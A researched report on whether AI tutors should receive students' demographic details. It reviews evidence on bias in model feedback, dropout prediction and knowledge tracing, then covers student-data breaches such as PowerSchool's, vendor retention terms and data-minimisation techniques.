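Diverse names gave the best predictions in every grade. Classes with names from all the groups also gave better predictions than classes with varied names from a single group. When the whole class shared one name, the choice of name mattered a lot. In grade 12, the correlation was 0.48 when every student was called Eun and 0.77 when they were all called Inaaya.

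It is unclear why the names helped. Acquaye and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model acted out stereotypes about how well different groups do at maths. But random ID codes such as STU000142, which imply no race or gender, produced between about 33% and 71% of the improvement, depending on the grade. Some of the benefit may simply come from varying the prompts, which would make the model's answers more varied too. The comparison of identifiers used only one model, so its results may not hold for others.

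The simulated students were also a limited substitute for real ones. They were fairly good at predicting how many students would get a question right, but poor at predicting the most common wrong answer. They matched it on only about 31–47% of questions, compared with 20–25% by chance. Models that were better at maths tended to be worse at imitating students, probably because they had difficulty producing realistic mistakes.

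Unlike a group prior, which makes Ben's score depend on his group, the names in this experiment did not affect any real student's score. They could have an indirect effect if a test maker relies on the simulated difficulties. If stereotyped answers make a question look harder than it is, every student who gets it right will receive slightly too much credit, whatever their background. In an adaptive test, where students get different questions, such errors could favour some students over others. Acquaye and colleagues recommend the method for screening questions before trials with real students, and those trials should catch most of these errors.

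Neither Morrison nor Matteucci and Veldkamp name an operational test that uses demographic priors, and Acquaye and colleagues name none that uses language-model profiles of students. Students would not be able to notice either practice during a test, because the screen shows only the questions. Schools that buy adaptive tests can ask the maker which variables set the starting estimate, whether they affect when the test stops, and whether they enter the final score.

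## Does background information help learners, or does it widen gaps between them?

Background details that barely make a test score more accurate might still improve a lesson, because a tutor has to teach students and not only measure what they know. The best argument for giving a tutor these details is that treating all students identically can ignore their needs. For example, a newly arrived student who is still learning English may learn very little biology from an explanation of photosynthesis given only in English.

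Support aimed at particular groups can also work. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) argues against using demographics to make predictions about individual students, but it cites research in which targeted support raised graduation rates among Black male students. There is also some evidence for culturally relevant teaching, which connects lessons to students' own histories and communities. Thomas Dee and Emily Penner studied an ethnic studies course that San Francisco high schools steered ninth-graders with low grades into. Among students near the grade cut-off, taking the course raised attendance by 21 percentage points and grade point average by 1.4 points. Effects that large are rare in education, and these come from a few schools, so other districts shouldn't expect the same results.

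Giving an AI tool one line about ethnicity is a much cruder approach than the San Francisco schools took. When Tan and colleagues described a writer as Hispanic, GPT-3.5 commented that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery", apparently in response to an essay about a landform on Mars. The San Francisco schools had a whole course and a teacher, and they chose students by their grades, so nobody had to look up a student's ethnicity.

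### Needs and labels

Needs and group labels overlap most in records of disability and language status. The label "has dyslexia" suggests that a student may read slowly or have trouble with spelling. A tutor can't tell from it whether to read the text aloud, allow more time, ignore spelling or change nothing, and two dyslexic students may want different things. "Needs text read aloud" specifies what the tutor should do. It also works for a student with poor eyesight or no diagnosis, and it doesn't suggest making the material easier.

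Even the help a student needs depends on the task. Reading a maths problem aloud removes an obstacle, but reading a passage aloud in a decoding test does the decoding for the student. The most useful instructions therefore specify both the task and the help. The examples below are invented.

| Label | What the tutor has to guess | A more useful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Has dyslexia | Whether reading or spelling is a problem in this task | Read maths problems aloud, and ignore spelling in science answers |
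| English learner | How much English the student understands | Define new terms in Spanish, and comment on the argument before the grammar |
| Low-income | What the student lacks, if anything | Set homework that doesn't need the internet |
| Hispanic | Whether the label matters at all | None follows from the label |

Tan and colleagues' experiment shows how models fill in what a label leaves out. GPT-4o's feedback to a student with a "learning disability designation" included advice to split a sentence into shorter ones. Without the label, the feedback was more likely to point out a vague word and call for the argument to be developed. Llama-3.3's feedback to a student described as Hispanic included a reminder to use "standard English spelling and grammar". The label gave no information about the student's English, so the model had apparently inferred a language need from ethnicity.

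Information about attainment can be just as vague. "Does not meet academic standards" is about schoolwork, but it doesn't identify what the student needs to learn. Students described this way got fewer suggestions about how to "strengthen" or "enhance" their arguments than students described as exceeding standards. A note that a student "makes claims without giving evidence" would have identified a skill for the model to teach.

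Labels can also be slow to change. Baker and colleagues distinguish a student's home language, which a school can't change, from English-learner status, which it tries to end by teaching English. They prefer a continuous measure of fluency to a yes-or-no category, because the measure changes as the student improves. A tutor that relies on an English-learner label from two years ago may still be correcting verbs for a student who now needs help with counterarguments.

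Labels can be useful, especially at the start. A school may have a diagnosis on file months before anyone works out which support helps, and a good teacher would use it to decide what to try. But an AI tutor can often offer the support to everyone and let students choose. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 middle-schoolers in Arizona could use during the 2025–26 school year. Goblins seemed to engage English learners and students with disabilities, who often make little use of such software. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that this was because students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, in Spanish or any of six other languages.

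That is only a suspicion, and the evidence that Goblins improved learning is weak. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may have been more motivated. If speech and translation do help, a tutor can provide both without receiving any student's diagnosis.

### What demographics add to past results

Another argument for including demographics is that they might better predict who will struggle, so that schools can help sooner. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested this at a large US public university. They trained models on earlier students' records, then predicted which students starting in autumn 2018 would not return a year later. One version used 58 variables, including school grades, first-term results and four protected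 attributes: gender, membership of an underrepresented minority, high financial need, and being the first in the family to attend college. The other left out these four attributes.

| Students | Accuracy with the four attributes | Accuracy without them | Accuracy of guessing that everyone returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 75.8% | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| On campus | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

None of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant, and a simpler model gave the same result. The attributes may have added so little because they barely predicted dropout at this university, even on their own. Only gender could plausibly have been inferred from the other variables. The attributes might contribute more at a university with wider gaps between groups.

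Yu and colleagues favour including students' background attributes in dropout predictions. They found that doing so slightly lowered the predicted risk for groups with higher dropout rates, which they see as compensating for existing inequality. They also argue that leaving the attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo.

However, the compensation could backfire. Among online students, those with high financial need moved down the list of predicted risk by an average of 60 places out of 6,939, while the others moved up by about 105. Such a list is meant to help staff decide whom to support. Students with high need dropped out more often than the others (45.8% against 40.5%), so moving them down could leave some of them without the support they needed.

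Baker and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Yu and colleagues. The evidence they review on accuracy is mixed. One study found that race substantially improved predictions of college grades, another found that demographics made predictions worse, and others found no benefit. They suggest that the results may depend on how many other variables a model has, because a demographic attribute can improve a model with only a few facts about a student more than one with a full term of grades.

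Baker and colleagues object to using demographics in predictions mainly because a school can respond to a student's absences or missing homework but can't change the student's race. A model that relies on race may also give less weight to absences, because the two are correlated, and so hide a problem the school could fix. Its predictions, like group averages in an adaptive test, can also go out of date. A wealthy student who is failing may look safer to the model than he is. Baker and colleagues would therefore leave demographics out of the predictions and use them to check whether the model works equally well for each group.

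They allow some exceptions where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice. For example, if a college is unusually good at helping first-generation students graduate, it makes sense to recommend that college to them. But even here they worry that small differences in recommendations could gradually steer groups towards different colleges.

For decisions about individual students, Baker and colleagues have the better argument. Yu and colleagues' own results suggest that a university with good academic records loses almost no accuracy by leaving the attributes out. When Baker and colleagues wrote, PowerSchool's commercial system for predicting which students were at risk used demographics, while those of Infinite Campus and BrightBytes did not.

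Newer work also finds that demographics add little to a person's own record. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compared many predictors of exam scores in courses on Python and game theory. Prior knowledge and the ranking of the student's university were the most reliable. Family background also affects which university a student attends, so the ranking doesn't measure attainment alone. In survey research, *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites evidence that people's earlier answers predict their later ones better than a demographic description does, and that adding demographics to those answers improves the predictions only slightly.

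### Predictions that don't affect any student's lessons

Demographics can be less troubling when they help estimate something about a whole group. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used data on 19,053 students from a US trial of an algebra curriculum. They described two students at a time to gpt-4o-mini and asked which would score higher on the final algebra test. The descriptions gave each student's race, sex, school-lunch status, state, level of schooling and pretest score, and whether the student was in special, gifted or English-as-a-second-language education.

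The researchers asked the model about each pair of students in both orders, because it might favour whichever came first. They then used how often it picked each student, along with the original data, to predict final scores. Such predictions help because one half of a trial may have stronger students by chance. Subtracting each student's predicted score from the real one removes some of this noise.

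A biased prediction doesn't bias the trial's result the way it could bias a tutor's choice of lessons. If the model underrates every low-income student, it does so in both the new-curriculum and old-curriculum groups, and random assignment balances these errors on average. The prediction also doesn't cause any student to get an easier lesson.

The benefit was small. The standard error of the estimated effect fell from 0.0733 to 0.0722, equivalent to having 3% more students. Lowe and colleagues don't report a run without the demographic details, so it is unclear whether they contributed anything.

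Their ordinary statistical model, without the language model's picks, better shows which facts mattered. The earlier test score was by far the strongest individual predictor (0.38). Race and lunch status were not significant, but special education (−0.14) and gifted education (0.11) still made a difference. These coefficients may understate the influence of race and income, because the model also included a combined prediction built from the same facts.

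### How a small difference could become a gap

A tutor's prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose a tool takes a label to mean that a student is weak, and sets easier work or holds back criticism. The student learns less and scores lower on the next test. That score goes into the school's records, where it seems to confirm the original assumption. Deleting the label then wouldn't undo the damage, because the next tool would start from the lower score.

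Suppose that each of 20 lessons leaves a student 0.02 standard deviations further behind than they would otherwise be. If the student never makes up any of the loss, the gap grows to 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 34th percentile. The 0.02 figure is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the loss per lesson, and it may be zero. The total also depends on what happens between lessons.

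| Invented assumption (the first lesson always costs 0.02) | Gap after 20 lessons |
|---|---|
| Every lesson costs 0.02, and the loss is permanent | 0.40 |
| Every lesson costs 0.02, but a tenth of the existing gap closes before each new lesson | 0.18 |
| The loss shrinks as the tutor sees more of the student's work (0.02, then 0.02 ÷ 2, then 0.02 ÷ 3, and so on) | 0.07 |
| Each loss is 5% larger than the last, because lower scores lead to still easier work | 0.66 |

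The audits described earlier give some support to the first step in the loop, but most of the differences in reading level were small, and some were in the opposite direction. The effects might therefore partly cancel out for a student who uses several tools, but a student who uses one tool all year could get the same bias in every lesson.

### Evidence from teachers' expectations

The closest evidence on whether lower expectations reduce learning comes from human teachers. In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a California elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make rapid progress, when the researchers had actually picked the children at random. By the end of the school year, these children had gained about four more IQ points than their classmates, with most of the difference in the first two grades. Critics,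 including the psychologist Robert Thorndike, argued that the IQ test was too unreliable for children that young.

Later research found smaller effects. In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments and found that teachers' expectations had an average effect on IQ of about 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was larger when teachers had only just met the children and mostly disappeared when teachers had known them for more than two weeks. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations can be self-fulfilling, but that the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They also argued that expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. The effects may be larger for students from stigmatised groups.

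This makes a typical gap of 0.4 look unlikely, though it doesn't rule out serious harm to some students. The experiments also mostly raised teachers' expectations, because tricking a teacher into expecting less of a child would be unethical. They provide less direct evidence about low expectations, the main worry here. Tan and colleagues cite research that links teachers' lowered expectations to stereotypes about English learners and students with learning disabilities.

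An AI tutor could do better or worse than a teacher. It can respond to a student's answers immediately, and the counselling experiment described earlier found that detailed records shrank the gaps between groups. But a tutor without a memory of earlier sessions starts each one with the same label in its prompt and no record of the student's work. It may never get past the early stage, when expectations influenced teachers most. A child whose teacher expects too little may get a different teacher next year, whereas a single model could teach the child every subject for years.

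### When a program decides that a student is ready to move on

Programs that track mastery use an explicit rule to decide when a student has practised enough, so the effect of a wrong assumption is easier to see. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, estimates the probability that the student has learned a skill and updates it after each answer. It uses four numbers: the chance that the student knew the skill at the start, the chance of learning it from each exercise, the chance of a lucky guess, and the chance of a careless mistake. The student moves on when the probability passes a threshold, usually 95%.

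In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) compared several rules for deciding when students should move on from a skill. They simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance.

| Rule | Slow learners who moved on without the skill | Fast learners who moved on without the skill | Average unneeded exercises (slow, fast) |
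|---|---|---|---|
| One model, fitted to both groups together | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| The correct model for each student | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

A single rule for everyone left more slow learners without the skill, which supports the case for tailoring. Doroudi and Brunskill quote a matching observation by Albert Corbett and John Anderson, the inventors of knowledge tracing. In Corbett and Anderson's tutoring program, below-average students got less extra practice than they needed and did worse on the test than the program predicted.

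But the simulation matched each student's model to their true learning speed. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that slow learners could correspond to students from poorer families, for example, but they have no data on how closely the two groups match. Any real demographic group would contain both fast and slow learners, so choosing a model by group would give some students the wrong one.

By their numbers, after a few wrong answers, a student needs four right answers in a row to move on under the slow-learner model, but only two under the fast-learner model. A student who hasn't learned the skill has a 4% chance of guessing two right answers in a row. Overestimating how fast a student learns can therefore do as much harm as underestimating it, because a slow learner labeled "fast" could move on too soon, while a fast learner labeled "slow" would spend time on exercises they didn't need.

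Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, define an equitable tutor as one that teaches every student all the skills in the shortest possible time. They recommend starting with any available information about the student, then adjusting to the student's answers. They knew of no public dataset with suitable background information, so they developed only the method for adjusting to answers. Their model weights several possible learning speeds by how well each fits the student's answers so far.

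We can apply the same idea to the slow and fast learners above. Suppose a student gets the first exercise on each skill wrong and the next three right. The table shows how the estimated chance that this student is a fast learner would change from three starting points.

| Chance suggested by the label | After one skill | After two skills |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% | 96% |
| 70% | 92% | 98% |

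An initial difference of 40 percentage points falls to about 8 after eight answers. Real students are less predictable, and their speed may vary between skills, so the label's influence would probably last longer. Still, as in an adaptive test, background information is most useful at the start, and a tutor should then rely on the student's work.

### When the records seem to confirm the assumption

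Baker and colleagues describe a study in which including students' race improved predictions of their course grades. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower final grades. The study's researchers saw this as evidence that race improves prediction, but Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model had learned to reproduce the instructors' bias. If so, warning those instructors that the students are at risk could make the problem worse.

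Checking a tutor's accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a tutor that teaches one group less and then correctly predicts that the group will score lower will look accurate. Tschiatschek and colleagues found a related problem in which a model could seem fair in how well it predicted students' next answers and still lead to inequitable teaching. To find out whether the label caused the lower scores, researchers would have to withhold it from the tutor for a random subset of students.

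### The missing trial

A literature search found no trial that measured real students' learning with and without demographic details in an AI tutor's prompt. The evidence is thin even for other kinds of tailoring. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that studies often rate the quality of a model's teaching, but much less often test whether adapting it to the learner works or whether people learn more. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) similarly criticises much research on AI tutors for assuming that access to information about learners will produce personalised teaching, without measuring whether it changes the tutor's plans. It finds better support for tutoring that adapts to a student's progress, although the gains tend to shrink in large programmes.

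The existing trials mostly test access to a tutor or the design of its help. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes two. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. In the other, high-school students whose GPT-4 tutor gave them hints avoided the drop in learning caused by an unrestricted chatbot, but they learned no more than students with a textbook and notes. Barshay reports that when Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their courses, their students' grades suffered.

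*TutorLLM* (2025) comes closer to testing personalisation. It describes a tutor that recommended material based on a running record of what each undergraduate knew. In a two-week study, students used it for 36% longer than others used general-purpose models, but it did not significantly improve their academic performance. Two weeks is a short time to detect an improvement, and the tutor used students' knowledge rather than their demographics, so the study provides little evidence about whether demographic labels help learners.

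A better trial would compare three versions of the same tutor. The first would receive only the student's work, the second would also receive past attainment and specific needs, and the third would receive all of this plus demographic attributes. Comparing the second and third would show whether the demographic data helps or harms students. Students should take the final test some weeks after the lessons, and markers should not know which version each student used.

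To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions, such a trial would need about 6,300 students for each, or about half as many if an earlier test explained half of the variation in final scores. Detecting a loss of 0.02 standard deviations after a single lesson would take about 39,000 students for each version without an earlier test. A university team would struggle to recruit that many, but the companies behind the most popular tutors could run the trial with their existing users.

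## What are the privacy risks, and how little data can a system manage with?

Nobody has shown that demographic details help an AI tutor teach, and sending them creates a privacy risk even when they don't change the lesson. Each prompt can leave copies of a student's details on computers that neither the school nor the family controls. For the eighth-grader in the opening example, an English learner from a low-income family, the number of copies depends mostly on the product the teacher uses and the settings the school has chosen.

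### Where the profile goes after the prompt

If the teacher uses a specialist school tool, the profile first goes to the company that makes it. MagicSchool promises to keep personal data only as long as necessary to provide the service and meet its legal and contractual duties, but doesn't specify how many days that is.

The tool then sends the prompt to the company that runs the language model. OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from such tools unless the tool's maker opts in. By default, it keeps logs of prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or someone might come to harm. If the maker uses OpenAI's service for storing whole conversations, OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes them.

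A maker can apply for an exemption called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or replies after processing them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers if it notifies the customers in writing. MagicSchool says its contracts require AI providers to delete data immediately after processing. That is stricter than OpenAI's default, so MagicSchool presumably relies on such an exemption, but parents can't check this.

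Many teachers use a general chatbot directly. The table shows the terms for three education products, as stated in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*, Google's privacy page of May 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*.

| Product | Who can read the profile | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teachers | The teacher, authorised OpenAI staff, and outside contractors who check for abuse | No set period on the help page |
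| Gemini app with a school account | The teacher, but no human reviewers at Google without permission | 18 months by default, 3 or 36 if an administrator chooses, or up to 72 hours with chat history off |
| Claude for Teachers, district account | The teacher, Anthropic staff who need access, and the district's main account holder, who can switch on access to every chat | The teacher or district can delete it at any time, and Anthropic deletes its copies within 30 days if the district leaves |

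OpenAI lets institutions that use ChatGPT Edu decide how long it keeps their data, but doesn't list this control for the teachers' plan.

All three companies promise not to train on school data by default. This matters because a model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them later, even after the original chat is deleted.

Other copies of student data are easy to overlook. ChatGPT for Teachers includes memory, so a student's label could reappear in a later chat. A teacher who rates a response from Gemini in Google Docs can tick a box to attach the prompt, and Google may keep this feedback for up to 18 months. Anthropic tells teachers with individual accounts not to enter identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to decide on its use. Each teacher must therefore judge what makes a student identifiable, which is difficult.

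### The PowerSchool breach

The largest recent theft of student data involved school records rather than prompts. Between August and December 2024, Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, used a stolen login to enter the network of a company that stores school records. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts (*Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025), he had students' and teachers' data transferred to a server he rented in Ukraine. The company later received a threat to leak the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless it paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin.

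The company was PowerSchool, though the prosecutors don't name it. Its assistant, PowerBuddy, was designed to draw on special-education plans and bus routes, and the theft exposed some of the same kinds of information. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, lists special-education status and medical conditions among the stolen data, and TexEdNews' *Texas AG Paxton Sues PowerSchool Over Massive Data Breach* adds disability records and school bus stops.

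The number of victims is still uncertain. The prosecutors' figures come from the ransom threat. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* lists 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, at about 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 customers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) lists nearly 50 million people in 4,700 school districts. In Canada, Global News reports about 5.2 million people affected, 3.86 million of them in Ontario.

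Lane pleaded guilty. In October 2025, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. The civil cases have been slower:

- In the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, the state accuses PowerSchool of misrepresenting its security to schools for years.
- In March 2026, a federal judge in California let students and teachers pursue negligence claims against Movate, a PowerSchool contractor.
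- Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page from one of the plaintiffs' law firms, listed the combined US lawsuit as ongoing that month.
- Canada's federal privacy commissioner dropped his investigation in July 2025 after PowerSchool promised better monitoring, according to FIPA's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach*.

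The provincial commissioners investigated the schools as well as the company. OIPC Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) stresses that school boards must protect sensitive data even when a contractor holds it. Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, told reporters that the amount of information schools had kept "aggravated" the breach. Better passwords might have kept Lane out, but only deleting old records would have reduced what he could take once he was in.

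A log of AI prompts is a less attractive target for thieves than a database of 60 million students, but each connected tool creates another copy of the data and more accounts to break into. Encryption does little to stop someone with a valid login, because the system decrypts the data for them.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws* describes a 2021 breach at Illuminate, a school software company like PowerSchool, that exposed students' race, disability and accommodation status. Unlike a stolen password, a leaked disability record can't be changed. In November 2025, Illuminate agreed to pay three states $5.1 million.

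### Identifying a student without a name

Removing the name from a prompt doesn't always hide the student. If the student in the opening example attended a middle school with 240 students, someone reading the log without the name could still narrow down who wrote the essay. The essay is a letter that addresses the principal by name, which reveals the school, and it mentions that the writer speaks Vietnamese at home.

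| Fact in the log | Students who match all facts so far |
|---|---|
| Attends this school | 240 |
| Is in eighth grade | 80 |
| Is an English learner | 6 |
| Comes from a low-income family | 4 |
| Speaks Vietnamese at home | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for a group of any size. Eight yes-or-no facts that each split the remaining students in half are enough to single out one student among 240, because 2⁸ is 256. In a district of 50,000 students, it takes 16 such facts.

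A classmate's parent might already know enough to recognise the student, but a stranger would need a list that links these facts to names, such as a stolen school database. One breach can therefore make it easier to identify students in other "anonymous" data.

A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires at least k people to match every combination of facts in a data set. If k is 5, the school would have to remove some details or make them less precise before sharing this log, since only four students match even when the language is left out. But k-anonymity can fail when the same private fact is true of all the matching students. If the records described all five students in a group as having a reading disability, a reader would learn this about each of them without knowing which record was whose.

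An AI system could also link private facts about a student by combining details from several people. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, gives a hypothetical example. A teacher uploads reading exercises for a group with a type of dyslexia. A student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks for help with a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. A system with access to all three could connect the child, the disability and the divorce. Sparks notes that studies have shown models re-identifying people from anonymised data in similar ways, though none used student data.

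### Disclosure, inference and reuse

An AI tutor's feedback can reveal sensitive information even without a data breach. If a comment begins "As an English learner, you should check your verbs", anyone who reads it learns the student's status, including a classmate doing peer review. A comment that mentions dyslexia would do more damage, because some students work hard to keep a diagnosis private and the comment would take that choice away from them.

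Immigration status is especially sensitive because a leak could expose a family to detention or deportation. Even if a school doesn't record it, someone could infer it, correctly or not, from other data in a tool, such as a home language, a recent arrival date and a sentence in an essay about a parent's missing papers.

Models can also create sensitive information that nobody entered. Suppose an AI tutor detects repeated spelling mistakes and saves "probably dyslexic" in its memory. No psychologist has tested the student, and the parents may not know that the note exists, but it could influence every later lesson. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as when GPT-4o misclassified many native speakers as English learners, and a false note can do as much harm as a true one if a teacher believes it.

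Finally, a company or school may use data for something other than teaching. *PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Reach $17M Student Data Deal* (Konnath, 2026) reports that PowerSchool and the Chicago Board of Education agreed to a $17.25 million settlement over claims that they had secretly monitored students' communications. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but it shows how expensive a dispute about reuse can be.

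More recently, in September 2026, Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers, a union, agreed on privacy rules meant to prevent reuse. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* offers them to every US school district from November 2026 as enforceable contract terms. The rules ban selling student data or using it in training, apart from a narrow safety exception, and require limits and reviews for memory and profiling. However, Sparks reports that Microsoft may still "improve products" with de-identified data about how people use its tools. That phrase could cover many uses, and the Maine example suggests that de-identified data may not stay de-identified.

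### What the example prompt needs

The simplest protection is not to send the information at all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this a legal duty called data minimisation. Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The GDPR's introduction explains that an organisation should use personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, which rules out information that merely might be useful one day.

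How much data a system needs depends largely on how the school defines the purpose. Almost any fact about a student can seem necessary "to personalise learning", but most are easy to rule out if the purpose is "to comment on passages that this student should revise". The table applies this narrower purpose to the opening example, where the instructions contain no name but the essay might.

| Line in the prompt | Does it change the help the student should get? | What to send |
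|---|---|---|
| 1–3. The tool's instructions | Yes, and they contain no personal data | Keep them |
| 4. English-learner designation | Perhaps, but it doesn't specify any help | A current need, such as "use short sentences in your comments", or nothing |
| 5. Low-income family | No | Nothing |
| 6. Assignment | Yes, because the comments must fit the task | Keep it, without the school's or principal's name |
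| 7. Essay | Yes, the tool can't comment without it | Keep it, with names replaced |

Line 4 is the only difficult one. If the teacher wants comments on the argument, the model needs only the essay. If the student can't understand the comments, the tool needs a reading level to write them at, which works just as well for a native speaker who reads slowly. The model doesn't need the English-learner designation in either case.

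A school might need to know students' family income to decide who gets a free laptop, but it doesn't have to share that information with the software that comments on their essays.

The same approach works for the other fields that school software can pass on. The school can send a grade level instead of a date of birth, and a single skill to work on instead of a full history of test scores. It can leave out race and sex.

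A student's support needs can still reveal something sensitive. Few students with good eyesight use large print, and "read maths problems aloud" suggests a reading difficulty. A prompt that includes these needs contains personal data that the school must protect, even if it doesn't name the condition.

Some companies already send AI providers very little student data. Fiveable's *School Data Privacy* states that the company's tool for scoring free-response exam answers sends the provider only the essay and the scoring criteria, without names or email addresses. The essay is the only one of the seven lines above that the tool sends.

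### How much a prompt can lose

The best available measurement of how little data a system can manage with comes from Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. They took 315 real requests to chatbots and marked the personal details in each, such as names, places and jobs. Each detail could be kept, made more general ("New York" to "a city in the US") or replaced with a placeholder such as "[NAME1]", which counts as deletion.

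For each request, a program started with the most private version, which was the most heavily edited, and asked a model to answer it. GPT-4o then compared that answer with the model's answer to the original request. If it was worse, the program tried the next most private version, restoring a little more detail each time until an answer was no worse than the original one. Some of the results are below.

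| Model answering the request | Details deleted | Details made general | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 could do without most of the personal details, but the smallest model needed most of them. GPT-4.1 still answered multiple-choice questions in medicine and law correctly with 98% of the details removed, although the researchers had chosen only questions that every model could already answer reliably.

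These figures probably overstate how easily a school could remove information. The researchers replaced any placeholders in an answer with the original details before judging it, so a letter to "[NAME1]" counted as a good letter. A school would need software to do the same. The requests also weren't specifically about education. A model can write a letter without knowing a name, but a good explanation depends on details such as "reads at a fifth-grade level."

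The method also can't protect a live prompt, because it needs the answer to the full prompt for comparison. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to decide in advance which details to remove, the models usually shared more than necessary and tended to generalize details they could have deleted. A school therefore shouldn't rely on a chatbot to decide which student details to share with it.

### Technical protections and their limits

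**Removing identifiers.** Software can delete names, email addresses and student numbers before a prompt leaves the school. This is easy and should be routine, but it misses clues such as the holiday in Maine. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two other models correctly inferred 3–8% of the deleted details from the edited text, depending on the data set. Both models were fairly old and were given one message at a time, so a stronger model with a student's whole chat history might infer more.

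In pseudonymisation, the school replaces each name with a code, such as S-4817, and keeps the list matching codes to names. An AI tutor can then track what S-4817 has mastered without receiving the student's name. The data remain personal for the school because it can reverse the code. A permanent code also lets someone connect every essay and chat by the same student, which makes identification easier. A new code for each session would prevent this, but the tutor could no longer link a student to earlier lessons.

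**Coarser categories** make a student harder to identify. In the invented school, replacing "speaks Vietnamese" with "speaks another language" increases the number of matching students from one to four. Replacing "eighth grade" with "middle school" might raise it to about 12. Some precision is lost, since a tool can't provide a Vietnamese glossary if it doesn't know the student's language. Coarser categories also protect privacy less than deletion does. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models recovered 6–15% of the details that the researchers had made more general.

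**Processing on the school's own machines.** If the model runs at the school, the prompt doesn't have to go to an outside company. The school then has to secure the machines itself, which a small district may do worse than Google would. A model small enough for an ordinary computer will also usually give poorer feedback. As a compromise, a small local model can remove personal details before sending the rest to a stronger one, although it will miss some. Encryption can't keep an essay hidden from the outside company's model, because the model has to read the essay to comment on it. Google says that Gemini can't work with files encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

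Deleting prompts sooner greatly reduces what a thief can take in one visit. If a school sends 100 prompts a day, a log that deletes each prompt after 72 hours holds about 300 at any time, a 30-day log holds 3,000, and an 18-month log holds about 55,000. Short retention helps less against an intruder who copies new prompts every day for months. Very short retention can also make it harder to investigate a complaint. If a parent suspects that a tutor gave their daughter easier work because of her disability, someone needs to see the prompt to check. The school could keep that record itself for a limited time, while the outside companies keep nothing.

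### Does less data mean worse teaching?

Some data improves the help a student gets, so deleting the wrong data could make a tool worse. In the counselling experiment described earlier, models treated groups more evenly when they had detailed grades and attendance records. A school that deleted those records but left "low-income" in the prompt would protect little privacy and probably increase the bias. The GDPR's data minimisation principle also requires data to be "adequate", meaning sufficient for the task.

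Even when student records are useful to an AI tutor, the school needn't share them in full. The school's system could keep a student's complete maths history and send only the next skill to practise. This would give the tutor a good starting point without giving its provider three years of test scores.

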